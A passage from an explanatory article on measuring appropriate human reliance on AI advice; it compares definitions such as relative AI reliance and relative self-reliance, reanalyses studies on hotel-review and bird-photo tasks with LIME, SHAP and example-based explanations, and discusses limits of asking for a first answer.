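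assuming she keeps every answer the AI agrees with. To beat the AI she needs more than 80. She would manage it with ratios of 0.75 and 0.80, which give 87.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as reaching this goal. Their formula requires people to keep right answers despite wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice. Meeting this condition is enough to outperform the AI, but not necessarily enough to outperform people working alone. For that, people must also correct more wrong answers than they give up right ones.

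### Competing definitions

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. Ten studies used what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which over-reliance and under-reliance match overtrust and undertrust in the trust table. Ten used the two ratios. The remaining two looked at whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or detrimental. Under this third definition, correcting a wrong answer by following correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although it counts as appropriate under the other two.

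The choice of definition has a large effect on the numbers. With the explanation, the doctor's over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%, if researchers divide the wrong advice she accepted by all wrong advice. It is 10/15, or 67%, if they count only the cases where her first answer was right. The appendix to the review divides the right answers she gave up by all disagreements, which makes it 10/35, or 29%. (The appendix also misprints relative self-reliance as a fraction with the same top and bottom, which would always equal 1.)

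### Hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used the two-step design with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the same task Lai and Tan had used. Each person judged 16 reviews. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the most influential words highlighted by LIME.

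| | First answers right | Final answers right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice only** | 55.5% | 53.9% | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| **With highlighting** | 53.9% | 56.3% | 38.9% | 69.5% |

When people in the first group disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Their relative self-reliance was high because they mostly kept their first answer in both cases. The researchers take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates don't support this.

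Highlighting increased that gap from 1.5 points to 8.3, which could be a real improvement in discrimination. But the 9.3-point rise in relative AI reliance is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The researchers argue that people didn't simply switch more often, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. It fell by 2.4 points, but the published test implies an interval for that change of about −10 to +5 points, so a fall as large as the rise in relative AI reliance is still possible.

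Accuracy rose by 2.5 points from first to final answer in the group with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points in the group without it, a significant difference (*p* = 0.02). Part of that 4-point difference is due to the highlighting group's first answers being 1.7 points less accurate than the other group's, probably by chance. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither group's final answers were significantly better than its first ones.

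Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, repeated the task with 302 people and added a group that read explanations written by ChatGPT. That group had significantly higher final accuracy than the groups given LIME explanations or none. But in their statistical model, explanations had no clear effect on relative AI reliance and were associated with lower relative self-reliance. The gain that Schemmer and colleagues found therefore still needs confirmation.

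The experiment also shows why it helps to have two ratios. When people earned a bonus only for answering correctly within 30 seconds, both ratios fell significantly in the group with ChatGPT's explanations. This means that people became worse at choosing when to switch, which Haduong and Smith attribute to rushing. If people had only become less willing to switch, relative self-reliance would have risen.

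### Highlighted features and similar examples

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs and gave them a reference picture of each species. The AI identified seven of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw the photograph with important areas highlighted by SHAP, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, or those two similar photographs with highlighting.

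| | First answers right | Final answers right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| **Highlighting** | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| **Examples** | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| **Both** | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Examples led people to correct more of their own mistakes but also to give up more right answers. The two groups with examples combined had higher relative AI reliance than the highlighting group, by 0.3 to 32.9 points (99% interval), and lower relative self-reliance than people without an explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6 points (95% interval). The researchers did not find that any explanation improved either ratio compared with no explanation.

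These effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points from first to final answer with examples and by 7.2 points without an explanation. The sum of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, minus 1, was 0.28 with examples and 0.30 without, so examples made people no better at knowing when to switch. Examples would have looked helpful if the study had reported only relative AI reliance, and harmful if it had reported only relative self-reliance.

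In a second task, participants predicted what the AI would say about four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the explanation matched its suggestion well, people with examples correctly predicted that suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than people with highlighting. Knowing what the AI had concluded evidently didn't help them reject it when it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have worked out what the AI was predicting without understanding why.

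The researchers found the trade-off only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and even there the evidence was weak. Less accurate participants improved more from first to final answer, because the AI's suggestions were better than their own. The researchers chose their comparisons after collecting the data, so a new experiment should test the trade-off.

### Objections to asking for a first answer

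Answering first can change how people treat the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In an earlier experiment, these techniques reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People may also become attached to their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest as a reason for the low relative AI reliance in their study.

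Comparing groups is still fair if everyone answers before seeing the AI's advice. But the result applies to people who have already decided on an answer, unlike a radiologist who sees the AI's box as soon as the X-ray opens. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating first answers from people who did the task without AI. Those estimates would show how hard each case is, but not what a particular doctor would have answered.

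Each ratio also uses only a few of a person's decisions. In the bird experiment, a typical participant had about three cases for each ratio. Someone who was right 80% of the time alone had about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on the seven photographs where the AI was right. Their relative AI reliance would then be 0/0. Casolin and colleagues entered 50% whenever a ratio was 0/0. This lowers a group's average for relative self-reliance, which was between 73% and 89%.

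Pooling everyone's cases avoids most of these gaps, but people who are often wrong then count most toward relative AI reliance, and people who are often right count most toward relative self-reliance. The shortage of cases is worse when the AI has a realistic error rate. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who is right 75% of the time without it would have fewer than four cases for relative self-reliance in 100 diagnoses.

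The design also doesn't suit people who can't attempt the task. Their first answers are guesses, and the ratios count giving up a lucky guess as over-reliance, even though the person had no reason to keep it. This is a problem for the hotel-review experiments, where people working alone were right only about 55% of the time. It would be worse for the high-school graduates who judged answers to difficult exam problems in the study by Palod and colleagues.

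Finally, these measures leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person, so they don't count some serious mistakes. In the pneumonia example, the doctor and the AI are both wrong about five patients. If an explanation exposed the AI's error and led her to reconsider, those patients would benefit, but neither ratio would change. Researchers should therefore also report how many final answers were right.

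### When to use the simple trust table

Researchers need people's first answers only to find out whether they changed their minds and whether the advice led them to better answers than they would have given alone. To find out whether an explanation changes trust decisions, researchers can use a control condition instead.

The trust table is the better choice when people can't do the task themselves or would normally see the AI's answer first. It also suits open-ended work such as programming, where a first answer could take an hour to write and might not be comparable with the AI's. A hospital needs only TT and TF to work out what fraction of the AI diagnoses accepted by its doctors are wrong, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether or not the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.
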